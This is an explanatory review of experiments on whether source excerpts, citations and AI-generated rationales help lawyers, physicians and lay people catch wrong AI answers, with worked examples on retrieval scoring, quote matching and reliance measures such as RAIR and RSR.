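# Source excerpts, generated rationales and how well experts catch wrong AI answers

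## What it means to catch a wrong AI answer

Professionals increasingly use large language models, AI programs that generate text, to answer questions about contracts or patient records. Some of the answers are wrong, and catching a wrong answer means rejecting or correcting it before acting on it. Many systems now display a passage from a document or reasons generated by the model next to the answer, which might help people catch errors. Experiments have tested whether these additions help, but they have measured success in different ways. Some measured whether people trusted the system more or followed it more often. Others measured how often people ended up right, and a smaller group counted how many of the wrong answers people rejected. Only the last measure shows how well people catch errors, and it can move in a different direction from the others.

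### One wrong answer, three ways of showing it

Take an invented case. A lawyer has a 140-page supply contract and wants to know whether her client can leave it early. She asks an AI system, and the answer is yes, on 30 days' notice. That is wrong. Clause 14.2 does give either party a right to terminate on 30 days' notice, but a sentence in Schedule 6, some ninety pages later, suspends the right for the first three years, and the contract is one year old. She might see the answer in any of these forms:

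- As a bare answer: "Yes. The client may terminate on 30 days' notice."
- With a source excerpt: the same words, followed by clause 14.2 exactly as it stands in the contract, "Either party may terminate this Agreement on thirty days' written notice."
- With a generated rationale: the same words, followed by "The contract has a standard termination clause with a 30-day notice period. It sets no minimum term, so the client does not need to wait or to show a breach."

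With only the bare answer, she has to rely on her own knowledge and the whole contract. The excerpt is genuine and contains nothing false, but it leaves out the information that would expose the error, so she will find the error only if the clause makes her wonder about exceptions. The rationale contains a false statement ("It sets no minimum term"), which she could look up and refute, but which is also the sentence most likely to reassure her if she doesn't look.

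A source excerpt is a passage copied from a document and shown as evidence for an AI answer. A generated rationale is text that a model writes to explain or justify an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds: reasoning traces (the intermediate text a model produces before its answer), summaries of those traces, and post-hoc explanations, which a model writes afterwards to defend the answer. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces, GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations, so a rationale can come from a different model than the answer.

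Some other aids resemble source excerpts but do a different job. Word highlights are the easiest to confuse with excerpts. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a technique called LIME, which estimates how much each word in a text contributed to a model's verdict and colours the words to match. The coloured words come from the document, but the colouring is information about the model. It could be accurate even if those words were no evidence for anything. A link to a whole document still leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. For the lawyer, a link to all 140 pages would barely reduce the time and effort she needs to check the answer. Confidence scores are another aid. In *Who Goes First?*, an experiment by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), veterinary radiologists saw percentages beside each possible finding. A score might help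 a reader choose which answers to check first, but it doesn't show where in the contract the problem lies.

### Why overall accuracy can hide missed errors

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, which is the share of all AI answers, right or wrong, that the reader accepts. The error detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the reader rejects. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, so a reader who rejects 30% of the wrong answers has an overreliance rate of 70%.

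Suppose a group of lawyers reviews 100 AI answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a comparable group reviews the same answers in a different format. The numbers are invented. The last column of the table adds a reader who accepts every answer without looking at it.

| | Format A | Format B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 4 | 16 | 0 |
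| Answers judged correctly (of 100) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 68% | 100% |
| Error detection rate | 20% | 80% | 0% |

All three columns give 80% accuracy. But lawyers using format A accept 16 wrong answers and reject 4 correct ones, while lawyers using format B accept 4 wrong answers and reject 16 correct ones, which they presumably spend time redoing. If accepting a wrong answer is *c* times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the mistakes add up to 16*c* + 4 for format A and 4*c* + 16 for format B, so B is better whenever *c* is greater than 1. In legal or medical work, *c* will usually be well above 1.

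Two groups can judge answers with the same accuracy yet accept right and wrong answers at different rates, as happened in an experiment by Palod and colleagues. They recruited high-school graduates online, 25 for each format, and gave each person eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with an AI answer attached. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw reasoning traces, and another saw a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, but the trace group accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones, while the two-sided group accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, so the difference in overreliance is roughly seven judgements, which is weak evidence for preferring either format.

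The acceptance rate alone is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who accepts its advice two times in three. On yes-or-no questions, the person is always right if they reject only wrong answers, but right only a third of the time if they reject only right ones.

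Scores for "appropriate reliance" need the same care because they combine accepting right advice with overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably improve how well participants caught errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

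### Answering first and revising afterwards

Even the error detection rate has a weakness, since people may agree with a wrong answer after reaching the same one on their own. Suppose the lawyer reads the contract herself, finds clause 14.2, misses Schedule 6 and concludes that her client can leave on 30 days' notice. Then she sees the AI's answer and agrees with it. This would usually be counted as overreliance, even though she didn't rely on the AI. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which includes experiments where people checked legal claims against contracts, points out this confounder.

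Schemmer and colleagues deal with it by borrowing a design from older research on human advice, the judge-advisor system. The participant answers the question unaided, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer that may differ from the first. The researcher now knows where each person started, and can compute two rates:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
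- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reader would score 1 on each. Someone who always defers to the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never changes their mind has the reverse.

Suppose the lawyers in format A of the table had written down their own answers first. On the 20 questions where the AI was wrong, say they had made the same mistake on 12 and been right on 8. They kept 4 of those 8 right answers and gave up the other 4, so their RSR is 50%, although their error detection rate is still 20%. Of the 16 wrong answers they accepted, they would have been wrong without the AI on 12, and the AI's answer replaced a correct one on 4. On the 80 questions where the AI was right, say they were wrong at first on 20 and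 switched to the AI's answer on 16 of those, so their RAIR is 80%.

Measuring RAIR and RSR separately can reveal an effect that an average blurs. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong on half of the reviews shown. Adding word highlights to the advice raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, which is no detectable change. So the highlights helped people take up good advice they would otherwise have ignored, but had no measurable effect on how well they resisted bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) later used the same two measures with domain experts, people trained in the field the questions belong to, in this case 46 physicians.

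However, RAIR and RSR both ignore every case in which the person and the AI start with the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases for two reasons. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer all match, nobody can tell whom the person relied on. If the person and the AI both start wrong and the person ends up right, they regard that as collaboration rather than reliance. This is reasonable for a study of reliance, but the second kind of case matters here. If a lawyer and the AI both overlook Schedule 6, and she then finds it by following a cross-reference in an excerpt, she has caught the AI's error as well as her own. The error detection rate counts this, but RSR does not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. This one counts as appropriate reliance under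 the older scoring but is excluded from RAIR and RSR. A fair comparison of formats probably needs both the error detection rate and RSR.

A study's design can also change how participants behave. Fogliato and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists the same 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time, against 65% for the second. The second group revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they had initially disagreed with the AI, and they rated the AI as less useful. On the findings where the correct diagnosis was most clear-cut, the second group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong and 94% when it was right, against 62% and 96% for the first group. With groups this small, the four-point gap is within the margin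 of error. People who have already committed to an answer generally agree less with the AI, whether or not it is right.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 had people answer first and revise after seeing the AI's advice. Twenty also used lay people or crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online, rather than people working in their own field. A lawyer who asks the AI before opening the contract has not formed an answer first, and may well resist wrong answers less than these experiments suggest. But Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) argue in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that participants who see the advice together with the question have less reason to engage with the task, which can push overreliance artificially high. Which design is closer to practice depends on whether the professional has formed a view before turning to the AI.

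### Why trust and helpfulness ratings are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they trust a system is much easier than planting wrong answers and counting how many they accept. Many studies do both, and some report only the ratings. But trust is an attitude, and it can differ from reliance, which is a behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues note that a person may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available.

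In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more also followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation). Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the system less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If low trust leads people to check the evidence, a format that raises trust could reduce checking.

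Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to whether an answer is right. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Participants reported more trust when answers had citations, even random ones, but reported trust was lower among those who checked the citations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review of research on clinicians, found that trust consistently predicted whether clinicians accepted AI recommendations, but that they often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

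The mismatch sometimes runs the other way, with people rating an assistant less favorably but relying on it no less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback on their answers rated unhelpful assistants as less persuasive and more deceptive, but their reliance on the advice showed no matching change. Ratings do occasionally match how well people recover from wrong answers. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw the AI's predicted probabilities gave the highest average ratings for trust and clarity, and also recovered from wrong predictions most often, 37.5% of the time against 16.2% for those who saw explanations written by a language model. However, the difference in trust was not statistically significant, and nobody could have known from the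 ratings alone that they matched recovery in this case.

Perceived helpfulness is no better a measure of whether people catch wrong answers. Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided post-hoc explanation was rated helpful most often, in 83.0% of responses, but the participants who saw it accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, more than any other group. Raw reasoning traces were rated helpful least often, in 56.5% of responses. When participants found a trace helpful, they judged the AI's answer to be right 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, 66.7% of their judgements were correct, partly because most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong.

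## How source excerpts are chosen and what they can prove

An excerpt can help a reader catch an error only if it conflicts with the answer or raises doubt about it. In the invented contract case, the lawyer saw clause 14.2 but not the sentence in Schedule 6 because the program that picked the excerpt left that sentence out. Programs pick passages in several ways, all of which can miss a sentence like that.

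### Three ways to produce an excerpt

**Ranking passages by shared words.** The program splits the document into passages, takes the words of the question or the answer as a query, and scores each passage. The standard scoring formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. A passage scores higher if it contains more of the query's words, if those words are rare in the document, and if the passage is short. Repeating a word raises the score, but by less each time. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives the formula in this form:

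score(*Q*, *D*) = sum over each word *t* in *Q* of: IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / ( *f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *A*) )

IDF(*t*) = ln( (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5) + 1 )

*Q* is the query and *D* is the passage. *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *A* is the average passage length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rarer words more weight. It uses *N*, the number of passages, and *n*, the number that contain the word. The settings *k*₁ (typically 1.5) and *b* (typically 0.75) control how quickly repeated occurrences stop raising the score and how much the passage's length affects it, respectively.

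Suppose the contract has 400 passages averaging 80 words, and the query is "terminate" and "notice". If 12 passages contain "terminate" and 60 contain "notice", the weights are about 3.47 and 1.89. Clause 14.2 is 11 words long, contains each query word once, and scores 8.8. An 80-word clause about delivering notices contains "notice" five times but not "terminate", and scores 3.6. Suppose Schedule 6 reads: "The right in clause 14.2 may not be exercised before the third anniversary of the Commencement Date." It contains neither query word, so it scores zero. If the drafter had written "no party may give notice to terminate before the third anniversary", it would have ranked near the top.

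Newer search methods use embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, so they can match a query to a passage that shares no words with it. *Latent Terms* (2026) still calls BM25 "surprisingly competitive" with modern neural methods. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 222 questions about clinical guidelines. BM25 ranked the right section in its top five for 72.5% of questions, and an embedding search did so for 79.7%. A language model that chose from short summaries of the sections found the right one for 91.9%, while returning about four sections per question. But each question had only one target section, so the comparison doesn't show how often any method finds a second passage that qualifies the first.

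Some systems write the answer first and find citations afterwards. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes one called SCILIRE, for researchers who extract data from papers. It uses a BM25 search to retrieve the three paragraphs that best match the model's answer, and puts the matching words in bold. A data-checking experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also gave people BM25 passages to check AI answers against. A search built from the answer's own words favours passages that resemble the answer, so it may miss a passage that shows the answer is wrong but uses different words.

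**Extracting quotes first and writing from them.** Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool for court staff who review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. It works in five steps:

1. Software turns the scanned filings into text and splits them by page.
2. An embedding search retrieves four or ten pages for each legal requirement.
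3. A language model copies out the quotes and tables it needs to assess the requirement.
4. A program looks for each quote in the filing, replaces the model's copy with the original text, and drops any quote it can't find.
5. The model writes a recommendation and an explanation from the quotes that remain.

Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which choosing the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together. But the model can't quote a page that the search never retrieved. If Schedule 6 is not among the ten pages from step 2, the lawyer can get the wrong answer even if every later step works as intended.

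### Matching a quote to the document

Language models sometimes change the wording when they copy, so some systems check each quote with a separate program. Zhang and colleagues counted a quote as verbatim if it passed any of these tests:

- Exact: the quote appears in the cited section character for character.
- Normalized: the quote matches once the program ignores capital letters, extra spaces, styles of dash and quotation mark, and markup such as bullets and reference numbers.
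- Elided: the quote contains an ellipsis, and the pieces around it appear in the section in the same order. Pieces shorter than ten characters don't count, and at least two must remain.

The last test can pass a quote that leaves out an exception. If clause 14.2 had begun "Either party may, subject to Schedule 6, terminate this Agreement", a model could quote "Either party may … terminate this Agreement" and pass, despite cutting the only words that point to the exception. However, for eleven of the fourteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested, quotes with ellipses made up at most 0.3% of citations.

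Fuzzy matching accepts near matches, so it can accept a quote that reverses the source's meaning. One common measure doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two texts. It rates "Either party may terminate this Agreement" and "Either party may not terminate this Agreement" as 95% alike. Worledge and colleagues use fuzzy matching only to locate the quote and then show the reader the original text, so the reader would see a "not" that the quote had left out. SCILIRE displays the strength of the match instead, and a reader might well treat 95% as good enough.

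### The argument for excerpts

The case for showing excerpts rests on five premises:

1. The excerpt is authentic: its words appear in the source as shown.
2. It is relevant: it concerns the question.
3. It supports the answer: read alone, it gives good reason to think the answer is right.
4. Nothing outside the excerpt would reverse that.
5. The reader inspects the excerpt and judges it correctly.

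If all five premises hold, the reader can reasonably accept the answer, assuming the source is correct and up to date. Zhang and colleagues point out that a clinical guideline may be outdated, and the parties to a contract may have amended it. To catch a wrong answer, the reader must be able to see that at least one premise fails.

Clause 14.2 meets the first three premises. Only premise 4 fails, and the lawyer cannot tell this from the clause, even if they read it with full attention.

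The system could have shown her other passages alongside the same wrong answer:

| Passage shown | Authentic? | Relevant? | Supports the answer? | Can she notice a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Either party may leave at any time on 30 days' notice" (invented by the model) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she or a program searches for the words |
| "The Supplier shall give notice of each delivery" | Yes | No | No | Yes, it doesn't concern her question |
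| "On termination, the Supplier shall return all tooling" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, it doesn't say when a party may terminate |
| Clause 14.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not from the excerpt |
| The sentence in Schedule 6 | Yes | Yes | No, it contradicts the answer | Yes, it shows the answer is wrong |

The passages about deliveries and tooling would raise doubt even if the answer were right. An excerpt that does not support an answer is a reason to check the answer, but only a passage like Schedule 6 shows that the answer is wrong.

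### Invented quotes and real cases that don't fit

An excerpt's authenticity is the easiest premise to check, but some excerpts are still misquoted or fabricated. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which collects expert scientists' assessments of AI reviews of research papers, lists five comments under misquoted or fabricated quotes. One expert wrote that the AI had misquoted the paper's author and then called the author's claims incorrect. In law, *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracker that, as of April 2026, had logged 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations.

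A real case cited for the wrong point takes longer to catch than an invented one. Cheong and colleagues interviewed 16 lawyers and one investigator who work or have worked in public defence in the United States. One lawyer said that the AI tools from the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis write text that sounds reasonable but often cite cases "that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. In the lawyer's example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defence might say that the courts are split and cite a decision as accepting the defence under certain conditions, "but when you read the case", it doesn't contain that holding. The cited decision is probably still relevant to the question.

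Another lawyer asked for the standard for ordering a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The AI cited a case in which the defendant's first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision concerned a later trial, and the mistrial was not at issue. The citation is irrelevant to the lawyer's question, although it would rank high in a search for the word "mistrial".

These are recollections, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They also concern citations to whole cases. A quoted passage might have exposed the Missouri error sooner, because the lawyer could have seen that it didn't contain the rule. But a model could also have quoted a sentence describing a party's argument that the court went on to reject, which might have made the error more convincing.

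### How often quotes support clinical answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the quotes in AI answers support the claims they accompany. They used four American guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing heart disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections, so the guidelines should contain an answer to each. Fourteen models from six companies answered the questions in two or three sentences, using the same retrieved sections and giving a short verbatim quote after each claim.

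The evaluation split each answer into sentences that make a clinical claim. It checked whether each claim had a citation, whether the quote was verbatim, and whether the quote supported the whole claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the fourteen models being tested, made the last judgement using only the question, the claim and the quotes. Two of the researchers labelled 70 examples by hand. One agreed with the model on 91% of them and the other on 89%. No clinicians took part as readers, and nobody scored whether the answers were right, so the results don't measure how well anyone catches errors.

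| Model | Claims with a verbatim quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

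Most of the larger models can copy accurately, but their quotes often cover only part of the claim. Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims had at least one verbatim quote. The quotes fully supported 55% of these claims and partly supported 43%. They gave no support to 118 claims and contradicted two. So readers will almost never see an excerpt contradict the answer outright, at least on questions like these, where the model is given the right material.

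The problem was usually an added detail. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quote included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. A clinician who reads only the quote can't tell whether the starting week came from the guideline.

Most such details did come from the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections again for the missing evidence, and it found a matching quote for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 claims of this kind. The last column of the table includes these recovered claims. An incomplete quote is therefore weak evidence of an error, and a clinician who rejected every claim with an incomplete quote would reject a lot of sound advice.

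A reader can see a smaller group of failures directly by comparing the claim with the quote. Some claims made a recommendation stronger than the guideline did, for example by changing "should" to "must", and others extended it to patients the guideline didn't cover. The judge found 40 overstated recommendations and 9 overextended ones among Claude Opus 5's claims.

The percentages depend on the prompt and the judge. The original prompt asked for a short quote. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quote that supports every point in the claim, the rate of full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. But the quotes also became 27% longer. Using a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, lowered the rate of full support for every model, by between 5 and 20 points.

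Even a perfect score in this test would not show whether premise 4 is true. The judge should return "fully supported" when given the lawyer's question, the answer "The client may terminate on 30 days' notice", and clause 14.2.

### What legal experts made of extracted passages

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, showed a legal expert passages extracted automatically from European Court of Human Rights cases. LEGAL-BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model than those behind current chatbots, predicted whether the court had found a violation. Two methods then selected the text that mattered most to the prediction. MaRC looks for a small set of words that would produce the same prediction on their own and whose removal would lower the classifier's confidence. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and keeps the passages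 whose removal changes the prediction most. The passages are authentic case text, but like the word highlights discussed earlier, they were selected for their effect on the model's prediction.

One expert picked passages by hand from ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation in each. A second expert, who didn't know the cases, saw only the passages chosen by the first expert and by the two methods, ISR and MaRC. The second expert judged whether each set of passages supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's passages met neither test in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven.

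Many of the passages were barely readable. They included "stated that, based" and "000.8. on 28", and some stopped just before a critical term. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches, which kept the order of events clear, and still used less text than MaRC (3,959 word-pieces against 5,183). Yet MaRC scored best of all the methods on the two main automatic tests of whether passages account for the classifier's prediction. A passage can therefore accurately show what led to a prediction without giving a lawyer any reason to agree with that prediction.

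This result rests on one expert's judgement of ten cases, and a current chatbot would quote full sentences, unlike the system in the study. The study also didn't test whether the passages helped anyone catch a wrong prediction. Its guidelines, which four legal experts developed over twelve trial cases, are more widely useful. They distinguish between passages that are irrelevant, relevant but unsupportive, or supportive of the opposite conclusion. Under these guidelines, a passage also doesn't count as support if it seems supportive only because part of the sentence was left out.

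That rule would catch a quote that drops "subject to Schedule 6" from the middle of a clause. It probably wouldn't catch an exception ninety pages away, since it deals with context missing from the same sentence or paragraph. Another check in the guidelines might catch the exception, because the expert reads the entire decision before judging whether the passages are enough. Namazov and colleagues left that check out of their main evaluation because they found it wasn't informative enough. So neither their results nor Zhang and colleagues' show how often text elsewhere in the source would reverse what an excerpt seems to prove. AI does sometimes overlook the back of a document. Three of the scientists' comments on AI reviewers criticize them for missing a paper's supplementary material.

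### Whether anyone reads the excerpt

Premise 5 depends on the reader. Everyone Cheong and colleagues interviewed stressed that a person must verify what the AI produces. But 59% of them hadn't used AI professionally, so this is mostly a view about what lawyers should do. In the Missouri example, verifying meant reading the case, which is the work a good excerpt is supposed to reduce.

Some studies require participants to inspect the evidence. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians had to rate every source the AI cited, and they judged 60.6% of the sources to support its answer. That figure measures perceived support, so it includes any source a physician misread as backing a wrong answer.

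## How professionals use cited passages

Two 2026 studies recorded what people decided when an AI answer came with passages from real documents. Chanda and colleagues tested physicians on dermatology questions, and Worledge and colleagues tested law students on debt cases. Average accuracy rose in both. Both studies also looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. The dermatology results for those cases were much worse than the average suggests.

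### Dermatology questions with passages attached

Chanda and colleagues, whose study came out in August 2026, recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Three were residents, and 33 had at least four years of experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice exam questions, which gave 736 decisions. Every question followed the same steps:

1. The physician chose an answer unaided.
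2. The screen showed the answer picked by CORA, a system that searches a dermatology textbook and European clinical guidelines, along with the passages it cited. For each passage, the physician answered the question "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?"
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

CORA gave only the letter of an option, so a generated rationale can't explain any of the results. A language model highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage without knowing which option CORA had picked. The researchers hid the names of the sources so that physicians would judge the text and not the publisher's reputation. They didn't warn anyone that some answers were wrong or give any feedback.

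Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answer and passages. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight scored the same and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The other answers were right both times (498) or wrong both times (105).

The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions where CORA was right from those where it was wrong:

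| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, physicians did worse with its help than alone. In 44 of these, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none ended with the right one. No excerpt led to the right answer in those 44 decisions, the way a cross-reference to Schedule 6 might have for the lawyer.

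(Seventeen of the 23 abandoned answers came where CORA was wrong. In the other six, CORA had picked the same right answer as the physician, who then moved away from it. Chanda and colleagues don't explain these.)

This problem would be slow to show up in average accuracy. Seeing CORA's answer raised physicians' accuracy by about 16 points when CORA was right and lowered it by about 18 when CORA was wrong. If physicians behaved the same way with a worse system, seeing its answers would still raise their average accuracy until it was wrong on about 47% of questions. They would probably become more suspicious well before that, but a hospital that tracked only the average could miss a lot of harm.

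### When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer

The central result comes from splitting the decisions by whether the physician judged at least one passage to support CORA's answer.

| | Began wrong, switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Began right, kept that answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage judged supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No passage judged supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
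| All decisions of this kind | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Suppose the lawyer had rightly suspected, from similar contracts, that her client would have to wait. She then reads clause 14.2, agrees that it supports the AI's answer, and drops her suspicion. Physicians likewise gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) after they saw support for the AI's answer. They gave up a wrong answer 77% of the time, so their own knowledge made some difference, but not much.

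In the 144 decisions in the top row of the table, the physician saw support and either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 84% of them, so switching was usually the better choice and it would be unfair to call it careless. Of the 75 comparable decisions where physicians saw no support, CORA was still right in 50, and physicians did not switch in 33 of those 50. Perceived support was a useful signal, but it failed in a minority of cases, and nothing on the screen identified them.

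Three physicians rated whether the passages supported CORA's answers to 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least two of them saw support and on 65.8% of the others. Those percentages imply 24 wrong answers, 11 of which the majority thought were supported. Rejecting every answer without perceived support would have been a decent filter. It would have caught the other 13 wrong answers but missed nearly half of the errors, and it would also have rejected 25 of the 168 right answers.

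The RSR figures are based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. The intervals allow for one physician contributing several decisions, but not for several physicians seeing the same question. A handful of deceptive questions could explain much of the result.

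Chanda and colleagues argue that no cited source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. This seems too strong, because a passage like clause 14.2 does support the wrong answer when read alone, and a physician who rates it "Supports" has read it correctly. Reading more carefully would help if the passage covered the right disease but never established the claim, but it wouldn't help with a passage like clause 14.2. The published counts don't show how many of the 23 cases were of each kind.

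### Is perceived support a cause of misplaced reliance, or a sign of it?

Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random. They sorted decisions by how each physician rated the support after seeing CORA's answer. The rating may therefore reflect a change of mind that was already under way, although the more natural reading is that the passage caused the change. A physician who had guessed in the first step may have found CORA's answer convincing as soon as it appeared, and then read the passage charitably.

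The questions might also produce the pattern. If two diagnoses resemble each other, a textbook passage about one will often seem to fit the other, and physicians will be unsure of their answers whatever the screen shows. The procedure may have contributed too, because someone who has just clicked "Supports" might feel awkward about keeping a different answer.

Physicians had instructions to rate support separately from whether they believed the answer, and a reminder appeared above every rating. This probably helped, but physicians who rated the same passage showed only low or moderate agreement. The ratings therefore depended partly on the reader, and prior belief may have influenced them.

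Ding and colleagues provide better evidence for a causal effect. In their experiment with 303 members of the public, they randomized whether answers had citations, so the citations must have caused the higher trust ratings. Irrelevant citations raised trust less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one. However, participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and a check meant hovering over a number to see a web address. The experiment shows that a citation can raise trust before anyone reads the source, but not how experts decide after reading a passage and finding it adequate.

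Experts may be less swayed by the mere presence of citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people voted between AI answers with web citations, answers with more citations tended to win, and supporting and irrelevant citations attracted votes about equally (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected the same kind of votes from researchers on answers to scientific questions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that the researchers preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The reanalysis didn't test whether the researchers noticed irrelevant citations, and choosing the better of two answers doesn't show that someone can catch a wrong one. Still, the physicians in the dermatology study weren't persuaded by the mere presence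 of passages either. They judged about four in ten unsupportive, and their trouble was with the passages they accepted.

The largest gap in the dermatology study is that it had no condition without citations. Physicians also defer to wrong advice that comes with no evidence, so some of those who abandoned a right answer for CORA's would presumably have done so with no passage on the screen. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all graduates of a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, and according to Chanda and colleagues, no evidence was displayed with that advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced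 radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The passages may even have protected some physicians. Those who found the evidence lacking kept their right answers 92% of the time, and a bare answer would have given them no evidence to judge. If RSR for a bare answer would have been between 35% and 92%, then whether excerpts help or hurt overall depends on how often a wrong answer comes with a convincing passage. In this study, that happened 23 of 48 times.

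Clinicians' ratings can't establish whether cited passages help them catch wrong answers. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows previews of its source text. They found UroBot's sources verifiable 84% of the time, against 35% for ChatGPT, and trusted it more. They judged only 73% of UroBot's recommendations correct, but the trial didn't measure whether they acted on the wrong ones.

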